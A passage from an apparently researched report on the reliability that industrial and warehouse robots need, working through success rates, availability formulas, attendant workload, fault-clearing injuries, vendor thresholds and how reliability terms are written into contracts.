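Counting operations instead of hours, as Exotec does with its missions, removes the effect of speed. SEMI's E10 standard also defines such a measure, mean cycles between failures.

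### When an average is the right measure

Electronics factories have good reasons to measure average accuracy. A circuit board can have a great many components and soldered joints, and each is a chance for a defect. IPC's *In-Process DPMO and Estimated Yield for PCAs* (2006), a standard from the electronics industry's trade association, sets out how to calculate defects per million opportunities for the steps of board assembly:

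DPMO = 1,000,000 × defects / opportunities

Santos, an engineer at Binghamton University, says that older quality charts, which simply counted defects, became cumbersome as the number of possible defects per product grew. Charts of defects per million appeared in the mid-1990s. Santos cites a researcher at the computer maker Packard Bell who defined "world-class" surface mounting, a way of attaching components to boards, as 50 or fewer defects per million. That is a success rate of at least 99.995%, while the robot with 99% accuracy makes 10,000 errors per million.

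Defects per million opportunities is a suitable measure for circuit board assembly because one bad solder joint needn't stop the machine. If a later inspection finds the defect and the repair costs little, operators mainly need to know how many repairs to expect. At 50 defects per million opportunities, a board with 1,000 opportunities for a defect has about a 5% chance of at least one, if defects are independent. Knowing the time between defects would add little, because nobody has to respond as soon as one occurs.

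Average success is useful for choosing between policies that are still far from ready. *RoboEval* (2025) compared several measures of simulated robot performance and found that success rate separated the policies best, although the policy with the most successes didn't have the smoothest or shortest movements. The average is a reasonable starting point for a laboratory choosing between 20% and 80% success, but it can't distinguish two robots that both succeed 99% of the time, so a factory choosing between them needs to know what happens in the remaining 1%.

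### Expected cost per hour

A buyer can combine frequency and consequence in one figure by listing the kinds of failure and adding up what each costs in an average hour:

expected cost per hour = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₙcₙ

Here *f* is the number of failures of one kind per hour, and *c* is the average cost of one of them, including the time of whoever deals with it. To get *f*, multiply the robot's speed by the share of operations that end in that kind of failure. If every failure costs the same amount, the sum simplifies to *Rpc*, and a buyer needs to know only the speed *R* and the average error rate *p*.

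The results in *Stow* show that how often a failure happens can be a poor guide to how much it costs. At 224 successful items an hour and 85.86% success, the robot makes about 261 attempts an hour. The costs per failure in this table are invented.

| Kind of failure | Failures per hour | Cost of each | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item returned to the queue | 24.3 | $0.05 | $1.21 |
| Item dropped | 9.8 | $1 | $9.83 |
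| Other defect | 2.1 | $1 | $2.14 |
| Damage | 0.64 | $15 | $9.55 |
| Total | 36.9 | | $22.73 |

With these costs, damage accounts for under 2% of the failures but 42% of the total cost. Halving the number of items returned to the queue would raise the success rate from 85.9% to 90.5% and save about 60 cents an hour, while halving the damage would save nearly $5 an hour but raise the success rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

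The sum holds even if failures are related, because averages add up either way. But it assumes that the cost per failure stays the same, and that can change when failures cluster. Ten items dropped in a row may block the robot's path and cost far more than ten separate drops, or they may need only one visit from a cleaner.

Undetected errors are hard to include because the robot's log doesn't contain them. Amazon had people check all 100,000 attempts, which few buyers will do. Measuring rare failures also takes a lot of data. At the damage rate in *Stow*, a 500-attempt trial has about a 30% chance of including no damaged items, which would leave the second-largest cost out of the calculation.

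## How many stops will operators and production lines put up with?

Each time a robot stops, its owner loses production and pays someone to get it going again. Both costs depend on how often the robot stops and how long each recovery takes.

The lost production shows up in the robot's availability:

availability = MTBI / (MTBI + mean time to recover)

Gershwin (2016), in *Single-part-type, multiple stage systems*, gives the same formula for any unreliable production machine, with mean time to fail in place of MTBI. Gershwin stresses that mean time to fail must be measured in working time.

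Suppose every failed operation stops the robot for two minutes while a person fixes the problem. At 600 operations an hour and 99% success, the robot runs for ten minutes and then stops for two, so its availability is 10/12, or 83%. At 99.9% success, it runs for 100 minutes between stops, and its availability is 98%.

The same figures limit how many robots one attendant can look after. A 99% robot takes up two minutes of the attendant's time in every twelve, so six of them would fill the whole shift. A 99.9% robot takes up two minutes in every 102, so the limit is 51.

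| Success rate | 30-second recovery | 2-minute recovery | 12-minute recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% available, up to 21 robots | 83%, up to 6 | 45%, 1 |
| 99.9% | 99.5%, up to 201 | 98%, up to 51 | 89%, up to 9 |
| 99.99% | 99.95%, up to 2,001 | 99.8%, up to 501 | 98.8%, up to 84 |

If an attendant costs $30 an hour (an invented wage) and each recovery takes two minutes, attendance adds at least $5 an hour to the cost of each 99% robot, but only about 59 cents an hour for each 99.9% robot.

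Two minutes is quick by factory standards. The median stop in Jones's logs lasted more than twice as long. Sickler's figures for the average cell imply a recovery of about 12 minutes, and Sickler reports that people fix three-quarters of the problems outside the robot within that time. A dropped grocery item should take less time to deal with than a failed welding gun, but the attendant still has to notice the stop and walk over.

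### When several robots stop at once

Six robots that are 99% reliable keep one attendant exactly busy only if they fail one at a time. In practice, two will sometimes stop together, and one has to wait for the attendant. Queueing theorists call this the machine interference problem. *A survey of the machine interference problem* (Haque and Armstrong, 2007) describes a shift in research towards models with random rather than fixed times.

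A simple version has *N* machines and one attendant, with running and repair times that both follow an exponential distribution. (This means that a robot is as likely to stop in the next minute whether it has just restarted or has been running for an hour.) Sztrik and Bunday (1993), in *Machine interference problem with a random environment*, start from these assumptions and let the averages change with conditions. If the averages stay fixed and *a* is the repair time divided by the MTBI, the share of time in which the attendant has nothing to do is

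P₀ = 1 / (1 + Na + N(N − 1)a² + … + N!aᴺ)

and the average number of robots running is (1 − P₀)/a. For two-minute repairs, this gives:

| Robots per attendant | Attendant busy | Average wait before a repair starts | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 99% success | 17% | none | 83% |
| 3 robots, 99% success | 47% | 45 seconds | 78% |
| 6 robots, 99% success | 81% | 2 min 51 s | 67% |
| 25 robots, 99.9% success | 48% | 1 min 38 s | 96% |
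| 51 robots, 99.9% success | 91% | 10 min 29 s | 89% |

At the theoretical limit of six robots, each stop lasts nearly five minutes instead of two, and about four robots are running at any moment. With three robots the wait is short, but the attendant is idle for more than half of the shift. When two attendants share twelve 99% robots, the average wait falls from 2 minutes 51 seconds to just under 2 minutes, because one can cover when the other is busy.

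Researchers who study how people control robots use a similar measure called fan-out. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) defines it as the time a robot works usefully after an instruction (activity time) divided by the time a person has to spend dealing with it (interaction time). For the 99% robot, fan-out is 10/2, or five. The limit above was six because it also counts the robot under repair.

*FleetScape* (2026) used the measure to choose the number of drones for a study of human supervisors. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these tasks were take-offs, which took about five seconds, and the rest took 38 to 51 seconds. With these figures, the formula gives roughly nine to twelve drones per person.

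Fan-out doesn't allow for waiting, and it treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood doubted that it was, arguing that a person with more robots spends longer choosing which one to help and working out what has happened to it, before solving any problem. In their simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014).

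In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), people remotely helped automated vehicles past road works. Here too, stopped vehicles waited longer for attention on average as the number of requests rose. The wait was shortest when operators planned a path for the vehicle and longest when they guided its trajectory.

Robots may still have to wait for help when the operator's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed how much help single robots needed while they practised four handling tasks, and estimated that ten such robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time. The study notes that these averages don't limit how many alerts can come at once. At 30.8%, the queueing formula suggests that about 27% of alerts would come while the operator was already busy.

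Robots also need people for reasons other than failure. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots that carry supplies around a hospital, where staff had to load them, receive the goods, clean the robots and sometimes rescue them. On a standardised daily scale, this support rose from about 29 minutes with one robot to between 96 and 100 minutes with four. A calculation based only on failures would have missed most of it. Once the simulation scheduled all the support work, every robot fleet tested made more late deliveries than human staff alone.

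### Robots in a line

A stop costs more when other machines depend on the robot. If ten stations pass parts directly from one to the next, any one of them can halt all ten. Gershwin gives a formula for such a line, due to Buzacott, which assumes that the stations run at the same speed and that only one is down at a time:

availability of the line = 1 / (1 + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here *d* is a station's average time to recover divided by its average running time between stops. A station with 98% availability has a *d* of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. Ten of them give 1/1.204, so the line is available 83% of the time. (Multiplying 0.98 by itself ten times gives slightly less, 81.7%, because it wrongly lets stations break down while the line is already standing still.)

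A robot with a 99.9% success rate and two-minute recoveries gives a station with 98% availability. Ten of these stations in a row, with no buffers between them, have about the same availability as a single station whose robot has a 99% success rate. For the line to reach 95%, each station would need about 99.5% availability, or one two-minute stop every 6 hours 20 minutes.

Buffers, which are stores of parts between stations, recover some of the loss. At 600 parts an hour, a buffer of 20 parts keeps the next station working through a two-minute stop, while a 12-minute stop needs 120. The station before the stopped one also needs empty buffer space for its finished parts. With unlimited buffers, the line would be as productive as its slowest station, so the ten stations could reach 98% rather than 83%. Lines with real buffers fall between those figures, and the buffers take up floor space,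 need handling equipment and tie up money in unfinished goods.

Without buffers, stops affect a line's output only through the ratio of recovery time to running time, so halving the number of stops helps exactly as much as halving their length. With buffers, the length of each stop also matters. Gershwin compares machines that are all available 90% of the time, next to a buffer that holds ten parts, and finds that the line makes more when stops are short and frequent than when they are long and rare. At 600 parts an hour, ten parts last one minute, which is enough to cover a 30-second stop but only the first minute of a ten-minute stop.

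Frequent short stops may therefore suit a line with buffers, but they are worse for the person who has to deal with them.

### How many interruptions people accept

Control rooms in oil, chemical and power plants have long had limits on interruptions. EEMUA 191, an alarm guide from an association of industrial equipment users, rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable for an operator when the plant is running steadily. One every two minutes is likely to be too demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable.

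A single 99% robot nearly uses up that ten-minute allowance, since it stops every twelve minutes, including recovery time. The attendants with six robots at 99% or 51 robots at 99.9% would face a stop every two to two and a half minutes.

The control-room alarm guidance applies best to workers who have another job, such as packing orders next to the robot, because alarms also distract control-room operators from their main job of running a plant. A full-time attendant's job is to clear stops, so a stop every few minutes may be tiring but doesn't interrupt other work. Clearing a stop may also take more effort than answering an alarm, which often needs only a few clicks, because the worker may have to walk across the building to the robot.

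Experiments on trust give a much lower threshold, but it is for whether an imperfect diagnostic aid, such as a warning system, helps people do a task. Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled studies in which people worked with and without such an aid. The participants could also see the raw information and knew the aid made mistakes. Below about 70% reliability, they generally did worse with the aid than without it.

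Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. From 12 studies, they estimated the threshold at 65%, but with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between people's performance and the aid's hit rate, false-alarm rate or the share of its alerts that were valid.

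The 70% threshold shouldn't be used as a minimum success rate for robots. At 600 operations an hour, a robot that succeeded 70% of the time would fail three times a minute. People can ignore a wrong warning and use their own judgment, but they can't ignore a jammed robot if they want its output. The threshold might apply to a robot that only suggests where to pick and leaves the decision to a person.

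Rein and colleagues show how easily a reliability figure can change with which cases are counted. They assessed software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. Its reliability was above the top of their interval when they credited it for a large number of cases in which it correctly gave no warning, and below the bottom when they didn't. Easy picks can inflate a robot's success rate in the same way.

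People's use of an aid doesn't closely follow its reliability either. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes people who kept depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability had fallen below about 75%, even though they would have done better to ignore it. It adds that dependence can change with how obvious the errors are. That could matter for robots, which often make mistakes no person would, such as closing a gripper on the air beside an object.

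Early experience also matters. Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) had people classify underwater vessels using an aid that was 75% reliable throughout, or that switched between 55% and 95%. When the aid started badly and improved, people slowly came to use it more. When it started well and got worse, their use fell by more than it rose in the other group. Operators might lose confidence in the same way in a robot that works well during its trial and then has to handle a harder mix of goods, although they often have less freedom to stop using it.

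A robot's calls for help are the closest match to the alarms in these experiments. Manzey and colleagues (2014) put people in charge of a simulated chemical plant and varied the share of alarms that were genuine from 10% to 90%. When few alarms were genuine and people couldn't check them, they left many unanswered. They ignored far fewer when they could check, but a heavier workload made them ignore more again. A robot can also raise false alarms, such as by reporting a lost item that is still in its gripper. An attendant with a camera view can dismiss such a call in seconds, while one who has to walk over each time has good reason to finish another task first.

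Attendants who distrust a robot can spend time on it even when it hasn't failed. Olsen and Wood first estimated how long their simulated robots could be left alone by letting them run until they got stuck. These estimates were too high because users stepped in early when they expected a problem, and many set only short, easy goals because they didn't trust the robots to work out small problems. If factory attendants do the same, each will manage fewer robots than the failure rate alone would allow.

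When a robot rarely stops, operators may trust it too much. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used the word "complacency" to describe how people monitor automation less when it seldom fails. An attendant who sees one stop a week may be slow to notice an error the robot has not detected, and out of practice at clearing a jam.

All of this evidence comes from simulations and laboratory tasks, mostly with aids that give advice. Field studies of when robot attendants lose patience are hard to find. Jones's factory logs come closest, but they record only what people fixed and how long it took.

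### Clearing a fault is dangerous work

A fenced robot is fairly safe until it stops and someone has to go inside the fence. Patrick Davison, then director of standards at the US Robotic Industries Association, said in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* that serious injuries are very unlikely during production and that accidents usually happen during installation, maintenance and troubleshooting.

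Death records support this. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years, 24 of them during maintenance. The records describe the type of maintenance in 17 of those 24 cases, and 12 of the 17 involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are the small jobs an attendant does after a stop. Layne describes one case in which a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker.

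Maintenance appears in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of those after. This may not be a real increase, because the space for describing each death grew considerably in 2011 and the later descriptions are more detailed in general.

Injuries follow a similar pattern in South Korea. Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, classified 369 accidents over about ten years. Maintenance accounted for 43%, and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but Lee and colleagues explain that these accidents involved irregular jobs, such as removing foreign material without stopping the robot properly, checking products, or taking emergency measures. Many of these jobs would count as interventions, so the 46% may not contradict Davison.

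Injuries are typically severe because the machine is strong and the person is close. In the Korean data, 52% of the accidents trapped or crushed part of the body. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 54 accidents with stationary robots in reports of severe injuries to US workers between 2015 and 2022. These accidents mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

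Most injuries that lead to an insurance claim are much milder. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims. The median cost was $532, but the average was $7,718 because six cases of permanent total disability accounted for about half the total cost. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, which Suresh and colleagues think may reflect better safety standards and technology. They don't separate fault clearing from other work, so the data can't show whether clearing faults became safer.

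None of these records includes how often people went near a robot without getting hurt, so nobody can calculate the risk of one intervention from them. A hypothetical example can still show the effect of more interventions. With two-minute recoveries and no waiting, a 99% robot stops about 10,000 times in 2,000 scheduled hours, and a 99.9% robot about 1,180 times. If every stop brought someone into the cell and one entry in a million caused a serious injury, a hundred 99% robots would cause an average of one such injury a year, and a hundred 99.9% robots one every eight and a half years.

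Frequent stops also make safe working expensive. Layne recommends a complete power shutdown for non-routine work, together with lockout, in which the worker fixes the power switch in the off position so that nobody else can turn it on. If this adds three minutes to each recovery, the availability of a 99% robot falls from 83% to 67%, while that of a 99.9% robot falls only from 98% to 95%. Someone who has to clear a jam five times an hour is under far more pressure to reach in while the power is on. (Some cells have interlocked gates that stop the robot safely for a quick job, which reduces the conflict but doesn't help if people find a way around the gate.)

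### From an hour to a day between interventions

Plus One Robotics' warehouse robots have made more than two billion picks. Its vice president of operations, Christina Gomez-Terry, told Robotics & Automation News in June 2026 that a system should be designed from the outset to run for at least an hour before it needs a person. She said that features added later to reach that point become "clunky and patchwork" and make it hard to expand.

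At 600 picks an hour, this allows one intervention every 600 picks. If each recovery takes two minutes, the robot would be available 97% of the time and one attendant could look after at most 31 robots.

Kristiyan Georgiev, a research manager at the warehouse equipment company MHS, wanted far fewer interruptions. Georgiev told Demaitre (2022), in *Picking Robots Gain Speed and Accuracy*, that the industry had no accepted measure of human interventions, but considered a visit every 30 minutes too frequent at a site with a single robot. Georgiev was aiming for one visit a day, while Plus One's standard of one an hour would allow ten in a ten-hour day.

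Georgiev estimated that half-hourly visits take up "50%", apparently of a person's time. At two minutes a visit, the figure would be about 6%. The higher figure makes more sense if the worker can't do much else between visits. A company with 30 robots can keep a full-time attendant busy, but a company with one robot has to interrupt someone who is doing another job or pay someone to wait. This is probably the main reason an hour between stops can be tolerable in one warehouse and not in another.

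Both thresholds are judgments by people who make robots, not findings from a survey of their customers. Gomez-Terry also presents the hour as a starting point for design rather than a level that satisfies customers.

Remote helpers, who see through the robot's cameras and tell it what to do, let each on-site attendant look after more robots. If a 99% robot needs a five-minute visit after every failure, its availability is 67% and an attendant can look after three. If a remote helper clears nine stops in ten, in 30 seconds each, and only the tenth needs a visit, availability rises to 91% and the attendant can look after up to 21. Each robot then needs a visit every 100 minutes of running time.

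This robot would pass a one-hour test that counted only visits, but it would badly fail one that counted every request for help, because it still needs a person every ten minutes. If the remote helpers' time counts as well, the company needs at least one person for every eleven or so robots. That is a large improvement on one for every three, but much worse than one for every 21.

Remote helpers can also serve several sites, so a quiet hour at one can offset a busy hour at another. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one operator guided four robots at once as they pushed objects aside to reach a target. Each attempt was limited to 300 seconds, so 20 attempts would take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time if run one at a time, or up to 25 minutes if run four at a time. With four robots at once, the robots spent slightly longer planning and succeeded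 slightly less often. On average, the system waited 15 seconds for the operator.

When a remote helper clears a stop, nobody has to enter the cell to do it and risk being hurt by the robot. But Georgiev noted that remote helpers can't fix every problem, and Gomez-Terry described hoses that tear after half a million cycles, not always in the same place. At 600 cycles an hour, a robot running continuously reaches that number in about five weeks, and someone on site has to replace the hose.

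## What reliability do factories and warehouses require?

The success rate a robot needs depends on how fast it works and how often its owner can accept a stop. To stop only once per eight-hour shift, a robot that performs 600 operations an hour must succeed about 99.98% of the time, while one that performs an operation every 84 seconds needs only about 99.7%. The table also includes two faster machines: a parcel-sorting robot at 1,500 picks an hour and an electronics line that places 100,000 components an hour.

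| Average stops accepted | One operation every 84 seconds | 600 an hour | 1,500 an hour | 100,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per hour | 97.7% | 99.83% | 99.93% | 99.999% |
| One per eight-hour shift | 99.71% | 99.979% | 99.992% | 99.9999% |
| One per 40-hour week | 99.94% | 99.996% | 99.998% | 99.99998% |

These figures assume that every failed operation stops the machine. If the robot recovers from nine in ten failures by itself, it needs a success rate of only 99.79% to average one stop per shift at 600 operations an hour.

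### The thresholds that robot companies give

Most published thresholds come from people who sell robots or help to build them, and they rarely come with data.

*Formic's 99.98% Rule*, Brett's account of a podcast interview with Formic's chief executive, Saman Farid, gives the company's minimum reliability as 99.98%. At 10,000 operations a day, that means two failures a day, compared with 200 at 98%. If the work is spread evenly over two eight-hour shifts, Formic's minimum allows one failure per shift. Brett quotes Farid only on the calculation for 98%. The 99.98% figure appears in Brett's own text, without production records to support it.

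Farid also says that a robot that is down for ten minutes has lost its customer. That is hard to take literally, since two failures a day at five minutes each would use up the ten minutes every day. (Brett's arithmetic is shaky here too. Two percent downtime over two shifts is about 19 minutes, not 38.)

Nomagic, which sells picking robots to warehouses, says the robots must be 99.9% reliable. Its chief executive calls this "the cost of being allowed in the building", according to Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*. The company applies the figure to the whole system, including older software that catches the learned policy's mistakes. In *The 99.9% Chasm*, an article on Nomagic's website, Gonzalez calculates that a robot with a 5% failure rate at 600 picks an hour has 30 accidents an hour. The error rate at 90% reliability is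 100 times the rate at 99.9%, although Gonzalez gives the factor as 50, which is correct for 95%.

Gonzalez hopes for a warehouse that runs for 16 hours without intervention, and even a 99.9% success rate falls well short of that. At 600 picks an hour, a robot with that rate would fail nearly ten times in 16 hours and would have to recover from every failure on its own.

Nomagic's chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, told Kahn that a robot often isn't economical if it needs a person's help even once an hour. By contrast, Plus One's Gomez-Terry considers an hour between interventions the starting point for a good design.

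In *The 2 a.m. problem* (Buntz, 2026), Thomas Brown, an engineering director at Jabil, calls 80% reliability straightforward and 99.9% "exponentially more difficult". Going from 80% to 99.9% means cutting failures by a factor of 200. Brown describes how hard that reliability is to reach, not what customers demand, and gives no figures for what each step costs. Jabil designs and manufactures robots for other companies, and Brown advises bringing in a manufacturer early.

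Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot and the warehouse robot company Robust.AI. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient* (2025), he says that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after its first laboratory demonstrations before it can work 99.9% of the time, and that each further nine takes another ten years. If errors fall at a steady rate between those points, reaching Formic's 99.98% would take about 17 years, which fits Farid's stated preference for proven parts over new ones.

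Brooks generalised his rule from a long career, not from measured failure rates, and learned policies may not follow its schedule. The rule also doesn't specify what is being counted. At a 99.9% success rate, a cart that makes ten trips an hour fails once in 100 hours, while a robot that makes 600 picks an hour fails once in 100 minutes.

Some sellers say robots need to be much more reliable. Ken Macken, whose company Workr rents out factory robots, told Robotics & Automation News that basic factory tasks demand "100 percent reliability", which no machine can achieve. Zizka, chief executive of Brightpick, which makes mobile picking robots for warehouses, says in *How to achieve lights-out warehousing* that running an entire warehouse with minimal human involvement takes something closer to 99.9999%. At 600 picks an hour, one robot with that success rate would average about ten weeks of nonstop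 work between failures. A fleet of a hundred would still average one failure every 16 hours 40 minutes, so the figure is more reasonable for a fleet than it seems for one robot.

High reliability thresholds also benefit companies that already have robots at work. In the subtitle, Gonzalez calls reliability "the last moat", meaning the one advantage newcomers can't easily copy. The 99.9% threshold may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to compare it with the reliability factories and warehouses already get.

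### What existing machines achieve

Electronics assembly has the most demanding error rates. A placement machine picks tiny components from a reel and sets them on a circuit board. Van Gastel, in *Improve margins by reducing rework*, an undated article by a manager at the machine maker Assembléon, gives these rates for misplaced components:

| | Placement defects per million | Success rate | Time between defects at 100,000 components an hour |
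|---|---|---|---|
| Best machines | 5 | 99.9995% | 2 hours |
| Industry in general | about 25 | 99.9975% | 24 minutes |
| Worst machines | 50 or more | 99.995% or less | 12 minutes or less |

The worst machines in the table produce a defect about as often as a picking robot fails when it does 600 operations an hour with 99% success, which is about six times an hour. Factories can tolerate this because a misplaced component or a bad solder joint doesn't have to stop the line. Van Gastel estimates that a repair takes about nine minutes on average. About one defect in ten gets past inspection, and by van Gastel's rule of thumb, correcting a defect costs ten times more at each later stage.

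Assembléon had a commercial interest in these comparisons because its machines use many heads to place components in parallel. Elsewhere, van Gastel credits such machines with 10 or fewer defects per million opportunities, against about 50 for machines that place components one after another. Better evidence comes from a customer, Alps Electric, whose Czech plant held its whole line, including soldering, to around 25 defects per million while placing one to two billion components a year.

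The machines achieve this partly because they handle standard components in known positions, whereas a warehouse robot may get a torn bag. Even so, EPP, a German electronics magazine, says component makers can't in practice supply the quality needed for 0.002 defects per million, and that 60 per million is more realistic.

Buyers of placement machines also have a common test, a 2011 IPC standard that measures speed and accuracy together because each depends on the other. The machine places standard components on sticky glass panels, which removes differences between factories. IPC warns users to expect different speeds on their own products. Measuring speed and accuracy together would also be useful for picking robots, since a supplier can often raise the success rate by slowing the robot down.

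In AutoStore's automated storage systems, robots run on a grid above stacked bins and bring the right bin to a worker. AutoStore's *Reliability* reports 99.7% uptime across hundreds of systems and a mean time between failures of over 3,000 hours. The two figures are consistent if the second is per robot. A system with 100 robots would then have a failure about every 30 hours, and 0.3% downtime would leave a little over five minutes to clear each one, which is plausible. But lifting identical bins is far easier than picking the items inside them, and uptime measures how much of the time a system is running, not how often its robots complete a task successfully.

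### What people achieve

Human picking accuracy is usually lower than the robot thresholds, but the two measure different things. *Benchmarking and improving distribution center metrics* (2026), by the forklift maker Yale, reports an industry survey in which the best fifth of warehouses picked at least 99.7% of orders correctly. Descartes (2025) found that users of its warehouse software shipped 99.6% of orders complete on average, ranging from 97.75% for home and garden goods to 100% for baby products. Their workers each picked an average of 23 orders an hour, which comes to one incomplete order for every 11 hours of picking, though stock shortages must account for some of the incomplete orders.

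An order can contain several items, so accuracy per item is higher than accuracy per order. If the average order has three items, getting 99.7% of orders right means getting about 99.9% of items right, which matches Nomagic's threshold. True accuracy may be lower because many errors go unreported. Descartes notes that customers who receive two items instead of one rarely complain.

These figures count wrong orders, not items that a worker fumbled and picked up again. A robot's success rate often counts every missed grasp as a failure. A robot with a 98% success rate that detected nearly all of its failures could therefore send out fewer wrong orders than a person and still need far more help.

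Beginners pick much less accurately than established warehouses do. In *Comparative Study of Selected Order-Picking Methods*, participants made 25 picks each. Those with paper lists got 6.86% wrong. Those guided by lights got 2.31% wrong, mostly because they assumed each light belonged to the bin above it rather than the one below. The Cartman robot's failures were similarly concentrated in one item, a pair of scissors.

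Good data on how often assembly workers make errors are scarce. *Evaluating Impact of Human Errors on the Availability of Data Storage Systems* (2018) collects estimates from spaceflight, air traffic control and nuclear power, and finds that people err in 0.1% to 10% of opportunities, or 0.1% to 1% in business and safety-critical work. At one opportunity every 84 seconds, 0.1% to 1% would mean an error every 2 to 23 hours. Figure's target of 99% loading accuracy for its robot at BMW allows a 1% error rate, the top of that narrower range. The comparison is very loose, because assembly is a different job from running a reactor or replacing a disk.

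### How requirements enter contracts

The European federation of materials-handling manufacturers (FEM, 1989) sets out three acceptance tests for an automated warehouse. The function test checks that the equipment does what the contract describes, the performance test checks its speed, and the availability test checks how much of the time it works. Running-in and measurement phases follow once the warehouse is in operation.

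The parties also have to agree on whose fault each stop was. Under a related FEM rule, the user and the supplier assess this together, so that the supplier isn't held responsible for downtime it didn't cause. Suppose a system stops for 20 minutes in an eight-hour test, and 12 of those minutes come from boxes that the customer's staff packed badly. The customer experienced 95.8% availability, but the supplier is responsible only for the other 8 minutes, which alone would give 98.3%. With an autonomous robot, the contract needs to state which badly packed boxes the robot should be able to handle, or the two sides will argue about those 12 minutes.

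Buyers can make large orders conditional on performance. Symbotic, which builds warehouse automation, reported that Walmart had committed to buy 400 systems for pickup and delivery orders if the systems met defined performance metrics. Walmart could order 200 more within 30 days of accepting the 220th system.

One weakness of acceptance tests is that suppliers can prepare for them. Gomez-Terry of Plus One told Robotics & Automation News that a pilot can pass its acceptance test with the right team and a good budget. The company's chief executive, Nieves (2026), in *It's Time for the Robotics Industry to “Prove it”*, advises buyers to ask for uptime over a full peak season, taken from production data, and for results from every site, including those that went badly. This is good advice, though the article doesn't include Plus One's own figures.

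After acceptance, an uptime guarantee can compensate the customer when the equipment is down too much. Boston Dynamics' *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) give a 10% credit if uptime in a quarter falls below 99%, and 20% if it falls below 95%. This guarantee covers the cloud software for managing a fleet, not the work of the robots, but it shows how much downtime a guarantee can leave uncompensated. The 99% level permits about 22 hours of downtime a quarter without a credit, and the credit stays at 20% however far uptime falls below 95%.

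The definition of uptime can matter more than the percentage. AutoStore counts an error stop only from the moment someone begins to fix it. If a robot runs for 100 minutes, waits five minutes for a worker and takes two minutes to repair, its uptime is about 98% by this definition, but it was available only 93% of the time. AutoStore says this measure separates the machine's reliability from the customer's response time, and it publishes a separate definition of availability that includes the wait. A buyer who bears the cost of waiting needs the availability figure. Neither figure covers wrong or broken items, so a robot that drops 2% of its parts without stopping has perfect uptime.

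Pay-per-hour pricing shifts more of the risk to the supplier. Workr charges $25 an hour with no purchase price, and Macken says customers stop paying if the robot doesn't perform. Robotics & Automation News (2022) reported that Formic's customers paid by the hour and owed nothing until their system was fully operational. By September 2025, Formic was charging a flat monthly rate. Formic's *Full Service Automation* says every full-service agreement includes performance guarantees, and the company promises to credit customers for downtime.

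A supplier that owns the robots and pays for repairs has good reason to make them reliable. If a technician's visit costs $250, it uses up ten hours of Workr's fee. But the customer still bears most of the loss from a stop. The plant in GlobalSpec's example lost $10,000 for every hour without production, so a refund of Workr's $25 hourly fee would make little difference. The customer may also pay the person who clears small stops. If that work costs $5 an hour for a 99% robot, it adds a fifth to Workr's fee.

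### Where a lower success rate is enough

The argument against requiring 99.9% reliability everywhere is that many failures cause very little downtime. Plus One's remote helpers usually need only about six seconds to tell a stopped robot which parcel to pick next, according to Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*. The company's robots work at 25 or more cycles a minute. At 25 cycles a minute, a robot that succeeded 99% of the time would need help about every four minutes. If each call took two minutes, the robot would be available 67% of the time. If each took six seconds, it would be available nearly 98% of the time, and one helper could in theory look after about 40 robots, or fewer if some had to wait for help.

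Plus One sells this remote service, so it has a commercial reason to accept frequent calls for help, while Nomagic has a commercial reason to call for high reliability. The calculation depends mainly on the six-second figure, so it doesn't apply to stops that need someone on site.

Some failures can also wait for the next shift. Zizka says that Brightpick's customers run full shifts without direct supervision at 99.7% success, and that the robots queue whatever needs a person for the next team. At 600 picks an hour, an eight-hour night would leave about 14 exceptions, which the team could clear in about half an hour at two minutes each. This works if the robot can set a problem aside and continue, and the order doesn't have to ship before the team arrives.

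A lower success rate may even mean less work for people. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* argues that robots make more errors when they take on harder goods but can still automate more work. Suppose a warehouse has 10,000 items to pick. One robot accepts only the easiest 70% and succeeds with 99.9% of them, which leaves 3,007 items for people. Another accepts 95% and succeeds with 99% of them, which leaves 595. The second robot has almost 14 times as many failures but leaves people about a fifth as many items to pick. The first robot would save people more time only if dealing with each failure took more than about 27 times as long as an ordinary pick.

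The low rate is acceptable only for failures with minor consequences, and better software reduces some kinds of failure more than others. Wang and colleagues estimated from a week's test with about 17,000 attempts that their new software could reduce wrong picks by 38% but reduce double picks by only 2%.

A buyer can therefore limit each kind of failure separately. If the buyer will accept an average loss of $1 an hour from each kind of failure, the permitted error rate is $1 divided by the product of the hourly speed and the cost of one failure. The first three costs below are invented, and the fourth is what one of Descartes's customers lost on each wrongly shipped order.

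| Kind of failure | Cost of each | Permitted frequency | Share of picks that must avoid it, at 600 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed grasp, robot tries again | $0.05 | 20 an hour | 96.7% |
| Dropped item | $1 | One an hour | 99.83% |
| Damaged item | $15 | One every 15 hours | 99.989% |
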